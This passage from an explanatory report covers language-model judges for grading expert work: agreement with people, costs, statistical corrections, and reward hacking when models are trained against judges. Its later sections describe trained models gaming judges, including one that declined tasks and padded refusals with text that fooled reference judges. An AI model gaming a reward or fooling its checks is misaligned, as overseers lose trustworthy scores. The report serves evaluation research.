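| Meets the task's checkable requirements | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Acceptable language | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| No invented facts | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

On language, two language-model judges agreed with each other as much as two people did, but a judge and a person agreed only 58% as much. The judges shared a standard that differed from the one people used. They matched people's ratings much more closely on requirements that anyone could check. The human raters were not necessarily experts, so the study compares the judges with people in general rather than with linguists or doctors.

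A fair test compares both the judge's scores and a person's scores with those of the same group of other people. If Mukherjee and colleagues had compared each judge with the average of three people's scores, the judges' correlation on checkable requirements would have risen from 0.42 to 0.52, above the 0.47 between two people. The judges would have seemed better than a person only because an average contains less random error than one person's score.

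Many evaluators average the scores of a panel of judges. Averaging can't remove an error that all the judges share, as with the cardiologists who had all read the same overoptimistic review. Mukherjee and colleagues measured how close panels came to the average score of two people. They report their results as angles, which the table converts to approximate correlations.

| Quality | One judge | Five judges | Unlimited judges (projected) | One more person |
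|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the task's checkable requirements | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Acceptable language | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| No invented facts | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

The panel of model judges did better than one more person on checkable requirements, but was projected to stay below that level on the other two qualities however many judges were added. Mukherjee and colleagues stress this failure, but the projection comes from only five judges, and the final gap on invented facts is tiny. The more useful finding is that going from one judge to five helps a lot, while adding more hardly helps. An evaluator who already has five judges would learn more from asking another person.

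The judges did far worse on a separate set of health advice in three Indian languages. Their scores had a correlation of about 0.18 with each other and 0.09 with people's scores. One small model's correlation with people rose to 0.18 on a related measure when it was shown examples that people had rated. That was higher than GPT-5.5's 0.12 but still very low.

### Endorsing a verdict and grading independently

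The highest agreement figures come from asking people an easier question, whether a judge's verdict is reasonable. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Graphs*, used a model judge to score long research reports written by a system they had built. They showed five people with research experience the reports, the judge's scores and its reasons, and asked whether each verdict was reasonable. Across 254 criteria from ten cases, the reviewers endorsed 97.5% of the verdicts, and 88.6% were endorsed by all five.

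The lawyers in Chen and colleagues' study graded without relying on the judge's marks, and their grades agreed with the judge's 79.4% of the time. The 18-point gap can't be attributed to the method alone, because the tasks also differ. But asking reviewers whether they endorse a judge's marks is likely to produce higher agreement. A reviewer who would have given a report 6 out of 10 may accept a well-argued 8. The judge's explanation also directs the reviewer's attention to the points it covers, so the reviewer may overlook what it leaves out. Someone who read Gemini's praise for the tutoring company could easily have accepted its score of 9.9.

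Endorsement is still useful for catching absurd reasoning. It would be much stronger evidence if the researchers mixed in verdicts they had secretly changed by two or three points. If reviewers also endorsed most of those, the 97.5% endorsement rate would be very little evidence that the judge matches experts.

### Order, length and a model's own family

Some judging errors, such as being swayed by the order of the answers, have nothing to do with the subject. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each MT-Bench question twice, then showed the two similar answers to a judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. When GPT-4's verdict depended on the order, it usually chose the first answer. The test is difficult because even a person might struggle to separate the answers. The usual remedy is to run the comparison in both orders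 and count a win only if the same answer wins in each.

Zheng and colleagues also padded 23 answers by adding a reworded copy of a list already in the answer. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4. Newer judges probably don't favor such crude padding. A general preference for length is harder to correct for, because longer answers are sometimes better.

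A judge may also favour answers from its own family of models. In 2023, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they had too little data to tell whether models favour their own answers.

Mukherjee and colleagues used a better-controlled test. They compared a judge's rating of its own family's answer with its ratings of other answers to the same question, then subtracted the same difference in people's and other judges' ratings. The remaining difference was at most 0.035 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. However, they could test only the Sarvam and Qwen families, and Patwardhan and colleagues cite evidence of judges favoring their own family elsewhere. Using a judge from a developer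 whose models aren't in the test, as Arnal and colleagues did, is an easy precaution.

### Small changes to a rubric

Even after a judge has passed every check, editing its rubric can make it less accurate in ways the standard checks miss. *When Rubrics Backfire* describes edits that look like natural refinements and keep the same criteria. These edits lowered judges' accuracy on particular subjects by up to 27.9%, while performance on the benchmarks used for checking stayed the same.

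An overall check can easily miss such a drop. Suppose an evaluator tests a judge on 1,000 answers, 50 of them about medicine, and the judge is right 80% of the time both overall and on medicine. After an edit adds an instruction to reward "appropriate caution", its accuracy on medicine falls to 60%. Those ten extra mistakes lower the overall figure by one percentage point, which is about as much as it would vary by chance. An investor who used the judge only for drug reports would not know from the overall figure that it had become much less accurate on them.

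Edits meant to improve a rubric can also make a judge noticeably less accurate. When Dev and colleagues had a model rewrite the rubric for replies to harmful requests in more detail, GPT-4.1's error rose from 9.8% to 43.6%. The judges in ResearchRubrics also did worse with longer rewrites. Evaluators should therefore compare a judge with experts again whenever its rubric changes, separately for each subject that matters.

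### A rule for replacing a human grader

None of these figures settles whether a particular judge is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a formal rule. At least three people and the judge grade the same 50 to 100 pieces of work. For three cardiologists who pass or fail drug reports, the test works like this:

1. Set cardiologist A aside. For each report, see whether the judge or A came closer to the verdicts of B and C. A tie counts for both.
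2. Calculate the share of reports on which the judge did at least as well as A, and the share on which A did at least as well as the judge.
3. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than A's share minus an allowance, ε, which reflects the lower cost and effort of using a model.
4. Repeat this for B and C, and correct for having run several tests. The judge can replace a human grader if it passes against at least half of the cardiologists.

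Suppose that on 100 reports the judge's share is 85% and A's is 83%. The difference has a standard error of about 5.7 points. With an allowance of 10 points, the judge is 12 points above the bar, or about two standard errors, which is enough to pass if the results for B and C are similar. With no allowance, it is only 2 points above the bar and fails. The same verdicts can therefore justify replacing or keeping the cardiologists, depending on the allowance, so the evaluator should choose it before seeing the results.

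Calderon and colleagues applied the test to ten datasets, with graders ranging from casual online workers to experts. On nine of them, at least one of six models passed with at least one of the prompting methods. Trying several models and prompts makes it more likely that one will pass by chance, so an evaluator should retest the winning combination on new work. Few of the studies above meet the test's requirements. EuroExec had only two graders per response, which is too few. Chen and colleagues just reach the minimum, with three lawyers and 50 questions.

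The rule also treats the other graders' judgments as correct. If all three cardiologists share a mistaken belief about heart drugs, a judge whose scores reflect the same mistake will pass more easily than one whose scores don't. Careless graders also make the test easier, because the judge only has to predict their colleagues' judgments better than they do.

A judge can pass the test without reading the replies. Suppose three psychiatrists rate how clearly a chatbot's replies state an AI's limits, and because they apply different standards, one always gives a 2, one a 3 and one a 4. A judge that gives every reply a 3 matches the other psychiatrists' ratings more closely than either the strict or the lenient psychiatrist does, and it ties with the one in the middle. It therefore passes, although it can't tell a good reply from a bad one. Calderon and colleagues offer variants of the test for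 cases where most verdicts are the same and for minority opinions, and an evaluator with a divided panel should use them.

If a judge matches experts on a sample, that result applies only to similar work. If a developer then trains a model on the judge's scores, the model's answers may become unlike those in the sample.

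## What expert grading costs and how far a model judge reduces it

The safest way to score open-ended work is to have experts grade all of it, but few evaluators can afford that. Most have experts grade a sample and use a model judge for the rest. The savings depend on how much each expert verdict and each model verdict costs, and on how many expert verdicts the model's can replace.

### Money and expert hours

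Marking answers can be cheap once a rubric exists. When Chen and colleagues had lawyers check their judge, they paid each one about $1.50 per question, or $221 in total. Each question had six answers to mark, so the rate was about 25 cents per answer. That is very low for legal work, so it isn't a reliable basis for other evaluators' budgets.

The rubrics cost far more. Three experts worked on each question in turn, and each earned $44.10 to $73.50 per question, for a total of about $154,000 across 872 questions. Only 649 questions passed quality control, so each usable one cost about $237. An evaluator pays this once and can then test any number of models.

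Specialists in other fields charge much more. *Metric Match*, a 2026 paper on choosing which items people should label, puts the cost of an expert oncologist at up to $500 an hour. At that rate, two specialists who each reviewed 100 drug reports, spending an hour on each report, would cost $100,000.

Reading time is a large part of the expense. Patwardhan and colleagues needed 1,980 gradings per model for GDPval, because three experts graded each of three attempts at 220 tasks. Each comparison took over an hour, so testing one model would have taken about 2,000 hours if experts had compared each attempt separately. Ranking several models' work in one sitting reduces the total time.

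The safety researchers who graded proposals for TASTE also needed time to discuss them. Baig and colleagues divided the 45 research questions into nine groups of five and assigned four researchers to each group. Each researcher spent 90 minutes grading a group alone and 60 minutes discussing it with a partner:

9 groups × 4 researchers × 2.5 hours = 90 hours

The experts spent 90 hours and the final test has 92 pairs of proposals, which is about an hour of expert time per pair. That figure leaves out recruiting the researchers and preparing the proposals, but the 90 hours also produced many judgements that the final test doesn't use. Ten people shared the work, so a panel like this could finish within a couple of weeks.

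Forecasting panels need many people. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) recruited 547 participants online, who were not proven forecasters, and paid them $20 for each weekly session of at least five forecasts, or at most $4 per forecast. If everyone had taken part, a week would have cost $10,940, not counting accuracy prizes of $50 to $200. For ForecastBench's human baseline, Karger and colleagues had 500 members of the public answer 20 questions each in a one-hour survey, while 39 superforecasters worked on theirs over nine days.

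### The cost of a replication

Replication is the most expensive of the three methods. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes an attempt to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers. The team completed 50 experiments from 23 papers at about $53,000 per experiment, or roughly $115,000 for each of the 23 papers.

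The project had expected to pay much less. Grens reported in *Reproducibility Initiative Shrinks* that the early estimate was $25,000 to $35,000 per study. Actual costs were soon closer to $40,000, and the organisers cut their target from 50 papers to 37.

The whole process took 197 weeks on average, or nearly four years. Laboratory work took only 90 of those weeks, designing the replication took 30, and reviewers' checks of the plan and the results took 41. None of the 193 experiments was described fully enough to repeat without asking the original researchers, and for about a third of the experiments those researchers didn't reply or were no help.

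### Scores that arrive after the model has gone

Scoring work by later events takes little expert time, but the score may come too late to help anyone choose a model. Metaculus published the results of its forecasting tournament for the first quarter of 2025 on 21 June, and those for the second quarter on 26 October. The published comparison with people therefore came more than five months after a forecast made in early January.

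Developers replace models in less time than a six-month test takes. Between October 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5, all of which appear in the TASTE results. Someone who began a six-month test of one version would typically get the score after two or three newer versions had come out.

A late score can still show whether a quick score was reliable, which matters for the next model too. But an investor deciding this month whether to rely on a model's drug reports can't wait for it. Repeated testing also needs continued funding. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, bot developers compete for $175,000 in prizes a year, and the main tournament restarts every four months.

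### Grading work the grader has just done

Experts spend much of their grading time understanding the task. An engineer who has just finished a piece of software already understands the task, so they could quickly grade an AI system's attempt at it.

Before starting, the engineer would save a copy of the project and write a short note stating the work's goal. Afterwards, a language model would turn the note into full instructions for an AI agent and draft marking criteria for the engineer to check. The agent would then start from the saved copy, and the engineer would decide whether its result could replace their own.

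If the task took the engineer 20 hours and each grade took one hour (5% of that), the engineer could grade 20 attempts before grading took as long as the original work. The 5% is a hopeful estimate rather than a measurement. An engineer who has just chosen one solution may also be unfair to a different one. The method suits real work whose goals become clear only along the way, which ordinary benchmarks tend to leave out because it is hard to grade. It would help less with a strategy paper, because writing one doesn't make it easy to judge whether another is better.

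### What a model judge costs

Model verdicts cost very little by comparison. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives prices for three language models of $0.37 to $4.11 per 1,000 verdicts, each on one criterion for one answer. Long documents cost more to judge because the model has more text to process. In *Autorubric* (2026), two model judges graded three systems' research reports on 65 questions for $130.06, or about 2.3 cents per criterion and 67 cents per report for both judges together.

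At $500 an hour, 67 cents buys about five seconds of the oncologist's time, so an evaluator can treat model verdicts as almost free. The remaining cost depends on how many expert verdicts are still needed.

### Correcting many verdicts with a few

An evaluator can't replace the experts with a very large number of model verdicts, because averaging them doesn't remove the judge's bias. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) marked ten leading models on a multiple-choice knowledge test, using answers from Llama 3 70B as the key. Llama 3 70B gets 79% of the test right, and the resulting ranking was badly scrambled. A model lost a mark whenever it was right and the judge was wrong, so being better than the judge could lower its score.

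A small expert-graded sample can measure the bias and remove it. The method is called prediction-powered inference:

estimate = judge's average over all items + average of (expert's score − judge's score) on the expert-graded sample

Suppose a model judge passes 62% of 10,000 drug reports. Cardiologists then grade 100 of them, chosen at random, and pass 48. The judge passed 60 of the same 100, so its pass rate was 12 points too high. We can subtract this difference without knowing its cause, which gives a corrected pass rate of 62 − 12 = 50% for all 10,000 reports.

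*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulates a case with a known answer. A new writing style improves feedback on practice job interviews by 1.5 points out of 25 but also makes it shorter, and the model judge scores longer feedback higher. Across 60 interviews, the judge's scores alone put the new style 0.08 points behind the old one. Adding human scores for both styles on 15 of those interviews changes the estimate to 1.43 points ahead, with a 95% interval of 0.53 to 2.32. The judge's scores did not show the improvement even though their agreement with the human scores looked excellent, at 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

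### When the correction adds noise

An estimate can still be imprecise after the bias is removed, because the measured gap between expert and judge is uncertain. Suppose half of the drug reports deserve a pass, the judge wrongly passes as many as it wrongly fails, and the evaluator can have unlimited judge verdicts. All the remaining uncertainty then comes from the expert sample.

If half the work passes, an expert's verdict, counted as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The gap between expert and judge is 0 when they agree and 1 or −1 when they don't, so its variance equals the rate of disagreement. GDPval's automated grader agrees with an expert about 66% of the time, which gives a variance of 0.34. At that rate, the corrected estimate is noisier than the experts' average alone. This simple correction helps only when agreement exceeds 75%.

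A better version gives the judge a weight, w:

estimate = experts' average on the sample + w × (judge's average over all items − judge's average on the sample)

If the judge passes more of the sampled reports than it does overall, the sample probably contains more good reports than usual, and the formula lowers the experts' average to allow for that. A weight of 1 gives the simple correction, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. With unlimited judge verdicts, the best weight leaves a variance of

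0.25 × (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the expert's and the judge's verdicts. The share of expert verdicts saved is therefore ρ². In this balanced example, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus 1. At 66% agreement it is 0.32, and the saving is 0.32² ≈ 10%. At 90% agreement it is 0.8, and the saving is 64%.

The table shows how many expert verdicts an evaluator needs for a standard error of 5 percentage points. Experts alone would need 100.

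| Agreement between judge and expert | Simple correction | Best weight | Saved with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 136 | 90 | 10% |
| 75% | 100 | 75 | 25% |
| 80% | 80 | 64 | 36% |
| 90% | 40 | 36 | 64% |
| 95% | 20 | 19 | 81% |

The saving grows slowly at first as the judge's agreement with experts rises above the 50% expected from a coin toss. A judge with 80% agreement replaces only about a third of the expert verdicts. The judge that Chen and colleagues tested against lawyers had 79% agreement, so it would save about as much. In practice the evaluator also has to estimate the best weight from the expert sample, which adds some error when the sample is small.

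### Why strong models are harder to grade cheaply

The balanced example makes the judge look more useful than it would be with a good model, because the model in the example fails half the time and good models fail less often. Dorner and colleagues proved that if a judge agrees with the experts no more often than the model gets its work right, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of expert verdicts needed by more than half, however many judge verdicts are added.

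As the model improves, its failures become rare compared with the judge's mistakes. If 900 of 1,000 drug reports are good and 100 are bad, a judge that agrees with the experts on 90% of the reports makes 100 mistakes, as many as there are bad reports to find. How much the judge saves on expert grading depends on how many of those mistakes are bad reports marked good and how many are good reports marked bad.

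| What the judge does | Bad reports caught | Good reports wrongly failed | Expert verdicts saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Makes both kinds of mistake equally | 50 | 50 | 20% |
| Makes only harsh mistakes | 100 | 100 | 44% |

Even the last judge, which catches every bad report, is wrong about half of the 200 reports it fails, so an expert still has to find out how many of them are really bad. The same 90% agreement saved 64% when the model passed half of its reports. An evaluator therefore can't tell much about the saving from the agreement rate without also knowing how often the model passes.

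The theorem applies when scores are pass-or-fail and the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time. It also assumes that the evaluator randomly picks the items that experts grade, and that the correction uses only the two sets of verdicts, without modelling which kinds of item the judge gets wrong. The researchers proved a similar limit for judges that give probabilities instead, but only for the weighted correction above.

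A more accurate judge can save more expert grading. If it makes half as many mistakes as the model it grades, the maximum saving rises from 50% to 75%. This can happen when checking work is much easier than doing it. A judge might reliably notice that a drug report ignores a failed trial, even if it couldn't have written the report. Narrow rubric criteria also make checking easier, although an expert has to write them.

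The limit seems to apply to GDPval, since leading models now win or tie more often than its automated grader agreed with experts. The comparison is only approximate, because the two figures treat ties differently and the agreement figure was measured on work by earlier models.

In tests on real data, the possible savings were often well below half. Dorner and colleagues used several leading 2024 models to judge the multiple-choice test and GPT-4 to judge everyday chat. When the judges gave firm verdicts, the saving exceeded half only when a leading model graded Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. It stayed below half when GPT-4 graded Llama 3 70B, which is somewhat weaker than GPT-4. The theorem concerns the difference between the judge and the model it grades, and both have improved since then.

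### Planning the number of expert grades

Later work turns these results into rules for designing a study. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, starts from the number of expert grades that the evaluator would need without a judge, n\*. If N items have judge verdicts and experts grade n of them, Kim's formula can be rearranged as

1/n\* = (1 − R²)/n + R²/N

where R² is the squared correlation between the judge's and the experts' scores. Suppose the evaluator would need 200 expert grades and R² is 0.7. With 2,000 judge verdicts, 65 expert grades are enough. With only 400 judge verdicts, it takes about 92. However many verdicts the evaluator buys, the number of expert grades can't fall below 200 × (1 − 0.7) = 60.

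When the judge is poor, adding more verdicts barely reduces the number of expert grades needed. If R² is 0.1 and the target is the precision that 100 expert grades alone would give, doubling the judge verdicts from 200 to 400 reduces the expert grades needed from 95 to 92. The evaluator also has to estimate R² in advance, usually from a small trial. If the estimate is too high, the study will have too few expert grades. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides software for these calculations and warns against treating the judge's verdicts as if they were as good as experts' own when planning a study, because doing so underestimates the required sample.

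Experts should grade more of the items where the judge predicts their grades poorly. In one of Kim's examples, the judge's R² is 0.8 for half of 1,000 items and 0.3 for the other half. To match 200 expert grades, the evaluator needs 33 from the first half and 61 from the second, 94 in all. Sampling both halves equally would take about 101. The gain is small here and reached only 12.9% in the most favourable case Kim compared.

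Based on simulations, Arawjo recommends using a judge when the squared correlation is at least 0.4, and dropping or improving it when the figure is below 0.2. At 0.4, adding the judge is like having about one and a half times as many expert grades. In the balanced example above, these thresholds correspond to about 82% and 72% agreement, so a judge with 66% agreement isn't worth using as it is. Arawjo also recommends 30 or more human grades for each system under comparison and treats 15 as the minimum.

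Evaluators with very few expert grades can reduce their error further by accepting a little bias, which the theorem doesn't cover. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often the judge wrongly passes and wrongly fails an answer, and uses the expert grades to limit those rates to a plausible range. This stops a few unlucky grades from producing an absurd correction. The method lowered average squared error by up to about 9% compared with standard methods, and by up to about 30% when answers were also grouped by the judge's confidence. The advantage was largest with few expert grades. If the range is wrong, adding more judge verdicts won't remove the resulting bias.

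### The sample has to resemble the work

All these savings depend on the expert-graded items resembling those that only the judge grades. Evaluators usually ensure this by drawing the expert-graded items at random from the full set. If the cardiologists choose the shortest reports, or the ones closest to their own specialty, the gap they measure may not apply to the rest. Arawjo calls random sampling "not optional". The evaluator also has to measure the judge's bias on reports that weren't used to adjust its instructions. Otherwise, the judge will seem more accurate than it is on new reports.

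A correction for one model may also be wrong for the next. In the earlier example, the judge's pass rate for the old model's drug reports was 12 points too high, and the corrected rate was 50%. Suppose a new model's reports sound more confident and the judge passes 74% of them. Applying the old correction gives 62%, an apparent improvement of 12 points. But if the judge's pass rate is now 30 points too high, the true rate is 44%, which is lower than the old model's.

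Another 10,000 judge verdicts wouldn't reveal this, and neither would the old expert sample, because it contains none of the new model's work. The evaluator has to pay experts to grade a fresh sample for each new model, and again whenever training on the judge's scores changes what a model writes.

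## What happens when models are trained against a judge

A model judge can agree closely with experts on a fixed set of answers and still be a poor guide for training, because training favours whatever the judge scores highest, including answers that exploit its weaknesses. This is called reward hacking. The score rises, but the work stays the same or gets worse. For example, if invented statistics raise the score, training makes them more common, even if the model has no intent to deceive.

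### How selection finds a judge's mistakes

Suppose half of a model's drug reports are sound, 49% are weak, and 1% describe an invented trial that makes them look unusually thorough. A judge gives sound reports 8 out of 10, weak ones 4, and those with an invented trial 10, and it passes any report that scores at least 6. Its pass-or-fail verdict is right for 99% of reports, so a test on 100 ordinary reports would probably show at most one mistake.

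The developer now has the model write n reports for each request and keeps the one with the highest score. That report is sound if none of the n describes an invented trial and at least one isn't weak. The probability of this is

0.99ⁿ − 0.49ⁿ

| Reports written per request | Judge's average score for the chosen report | Chosen reports that are sound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 | 50% |
| 4 | 7.8 | 90% |
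| 16 | 8.3 | 85% |
| 64 | 8.9 | 53% |
| 256 | 9.8 | 8% |

A little selection helps a lot because it removes the weak reports, but further selection mostly picks reports with invented trials. The judge's score rises with each row of the table, so a developer who watched only that score would think the reports kept improving. Reinforcement learning can do more damage than selection because it also makes the model invent trials more often in everything it writes.

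Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found the same rise and fall in an early controlled experiment. Human verdicts were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so a large judge stood in for people and its score counted as the truth. They trained smaller judges on 90,000 of its choices between pairs of answers, then optimized a language model against the smaller judges. When they kept the best of n answers, the true score followed

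true score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the model usually writes, and d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n. α reflects how quickly selection improves the work at first, and β reflects how quickly the judge's errors outweigh that improvement. The true score peaks at d = α/2β. Beyond twice that distance, the chosen answers are worse than unselected ones. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for values up to 60,000.

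Such a fall comes from errors that a model can find and repeat. Purely random errors would not produce it. If a judge's score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with the same spread, then on average half of any gain in the score is real. The score overstates the improvement, but choosing higher scores still improves the work.

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reach the same conclusion from 58 studies of imperfect automatic scoring. In one maths experiment they describe, researchers reversed the scores for a random 40% of questions, and the trained model still reached 72% accuracy, compared with 76% when all the scores were right. In another, the checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the trained model got fewer than 1% of its answers right, compared with 86% when the checker had no such flaw.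 A checker's accuracy on a fixed test doesn't distinguish random errors from consistent ones like this.

Training the judge on more human preferences helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the best achievable gain grows roughly with d or the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. When the number of comparisons is the limit, doubling the gain requires raising that number to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

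### A weak judge and a strong judge

Researchers do not know a real judge's weaknesses in advance, so they look for them by comparing it with better judges. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a comparison at Scale AI. The team trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer medical and science questions, using one judge's marks against a rubric as the training score. In each subject, they trained the model once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the marks but did not influence training.

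Every 25 training steps, the researchers picked out the criteria the judge had begun to credit since the previous check. They counted a new credit as wrong only if all three panel models rejected it.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel on medical criteria before training | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| New medical credits that the panel rejected | rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
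| New science credits that the panel rejected | rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score of the medical model | peaked at 0.293, then fell | still rising at 0.316 |

Before training, the weak judge's agreement with the panel looked reasonably good. The judge that Chen and colleagues tested on legal answers agreed with lawyers slightly less often than the weak judge agreed with the panel.

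The 65% is a share of new credits only. As real improvements run out, mistakes will make up a growing share of new credits even if the number of mistakes stays the same. The HealthBench scores are therefore clearer evidence of harm. By step 450, the model trained with the weak judge had lost a quarter of its peak gain, although its training score was still rising.

The wrong credits were split about evenly among answers that met only part of a criterion, answers that implied a point without stating it, and answers that made a related but different point. For example, if a rubric for the heart drug report required the name of a failed trial and the reason it failed, a lenient judge might credit a report that gave only the name. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as many. Using a stronger judge therefore reduces judge error but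 doesn't eliminate it, and it is more expensive.

### What the rubric leaves out

Even a judge that applies a rubric perfectly can reward the wrong thing. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original model's medical answers with those of the model trained under the strong judge. The panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. The same three models made both comparisons, so the reversal points to the rubric rather than careless marking.

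The trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness on a seven-point scale, but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. They were much longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

Rubrics can encourage this because their writers can list what a good answer should include but can't list every way an answer might mislead. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined, 90.2% of the weight rewarded including something, and 8.6% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. Suppose a rubric for the drug report gives one point for each of nine topics and one for making no false statements. An accurate report on five topics scores 6 out of 10, while one that covers all nine but invents three facts scores 9.

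During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since the team trained each version only once and didn't repeat the training with a more balanced rubric. The panel's marks on individual criteria agree with experts' marks about as well as experts agree with each other. But its overall preferences come from three models, and doctors might weigh completeness against length differently.

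Heavier penalties for false statements could help, but the judge would have to identify those statements, which is harder than checking whether a topic appears. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest improving the criteria instead. Training pushes answers towards the top of the scale, so a rubric has to separate excellent answers from very good ones. In their experiments, writing rubrics by comparing varied, high-quality answers substantially reduced the problem. Developers can also regularly compare answers without the rubric, as Mahmoud and colleagues did.

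### A model that also fooled the checking judge

A judge kept out of training is a useful check only if the model hasn't learned to fool it too. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) show how this check can fail in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference judge and trained smaller judges on its scores. They then trained a language model against each smaller judge and had the reference judge score the results.

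Models trained on smaller judges that gave a score straight away earned almost full marks from their own judge, while their scores from the reference judge fell. This happened at every size of smaller judge, though larger ones delayed the fall. Neither a penalty for moving away from the original model nor giving the judge rubrics written by the reference judge prevented the fall. The penalty was also disappointing in the experiment by Gao and colleagues, where it had much the same effect as stopping training early.

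Judges that reasoned before scoring only appeared to solve the problem. The reference judge's scores rose as well, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that one trained model had learned to decline the task and surround its refusal with text that made judges score it highly. It did so consistently in the 100 or so answers they inspected. They rewrote the reference judge's instructions to counter the pattern, but this didn't work. The same model scored 89.6% on a separate creative writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, ahead of Gemini 2.5.

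Agreement with the reference judge on a fixed set of answers had not predicted these results. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.90 for a judge that scored using rubrics but without reasoning first, and 0.86 for the smallest successful reasoning judge. Yet the reference judge gave low scores to the model trained against the first judge and undeservedly high scores to the model trained against the second.

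The reasoning judges had learned from the reference judge's written reasoning and may have picked up its weaknesses, but that can't explain why GPT-4.1 failed too. Judges from different companies seem to share many mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that found nine frontier judges carry about as much independent information as two. In Liu and colleagues' example, at least, anyone who read a few answers would have seen that the model wasn't doing the task.

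### Planting a known flaw

It is hard to study how hacking begins when nobody knows which flaw a model will find. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added known flaws to a judge. The judge gave a bonus for certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a particular layout. The team ran eight training runs of a small model, testing each flaw on both general instructions and health questions, and recorded the judge's score with and without the bonus.

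The model exploited the flaw in six of the eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. It began sooner when the rewarded behaviour was already common in good answers. On health questions, blessing phrases appeared about equally often in good and bad answers, and the model began to exploit them after 68 steps, compared with 460 steps for self-praise, which was less common in good answers. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because training on good answers also reinforces whatever tends to come with them. Models may therefore exploit the most natural-looking flaws first.

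Training with the unaltered judge raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that searched the training logs for signs of hacking, without access to the scores that excluded the bonus. Its estimates of when hacking began were off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that read answers one step at a time missed three of the six cases. A developer could use such an agent to flag hacking, but it doesn't fix the judge. Real judges are also likely to have several flaws at once.

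### Stopping in time

If the work improves before it gets worse, a developer could stop training at the peak. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) show how much this could help. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, also graded a separate set of answers. The model's score from Sonnet peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and had fallen 21.5 points by step 600, although the training judge's scores kept rising.

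Their remedy is to ignore a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that no single criterion reliably produces reward. Ignoring about half of the criteria reduced the fall to 16.4 points and raised the average score over the last 200 steps from 50.4% to 57.4%. This improvement is useful, but the score is still well below the ordinary method's peak of 67.5%. In this experiment, stopping ordinary training at its peak would have helped more than the new method, and a developer could use both.

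It is hard to know when to stop training. On maths problems, researchers can see when performance peaks because they know the answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that a developer can't identify the peak without such answers. A judge kept out of training can be used to estimate it, but only as long as the model hasn't learned to fool that judge.

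Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no second judge. They show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how much less likely the same answers would have been without it. The difference shrinks as the model absorbs what the rubric rewards. In training against the weak judge, it stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. But this signal can't detect gaps in the rubric. In training against the strong judge, the difference kept shrinking until training ended, yet the panel still preferred the original model's answers when it judged without the rubric.

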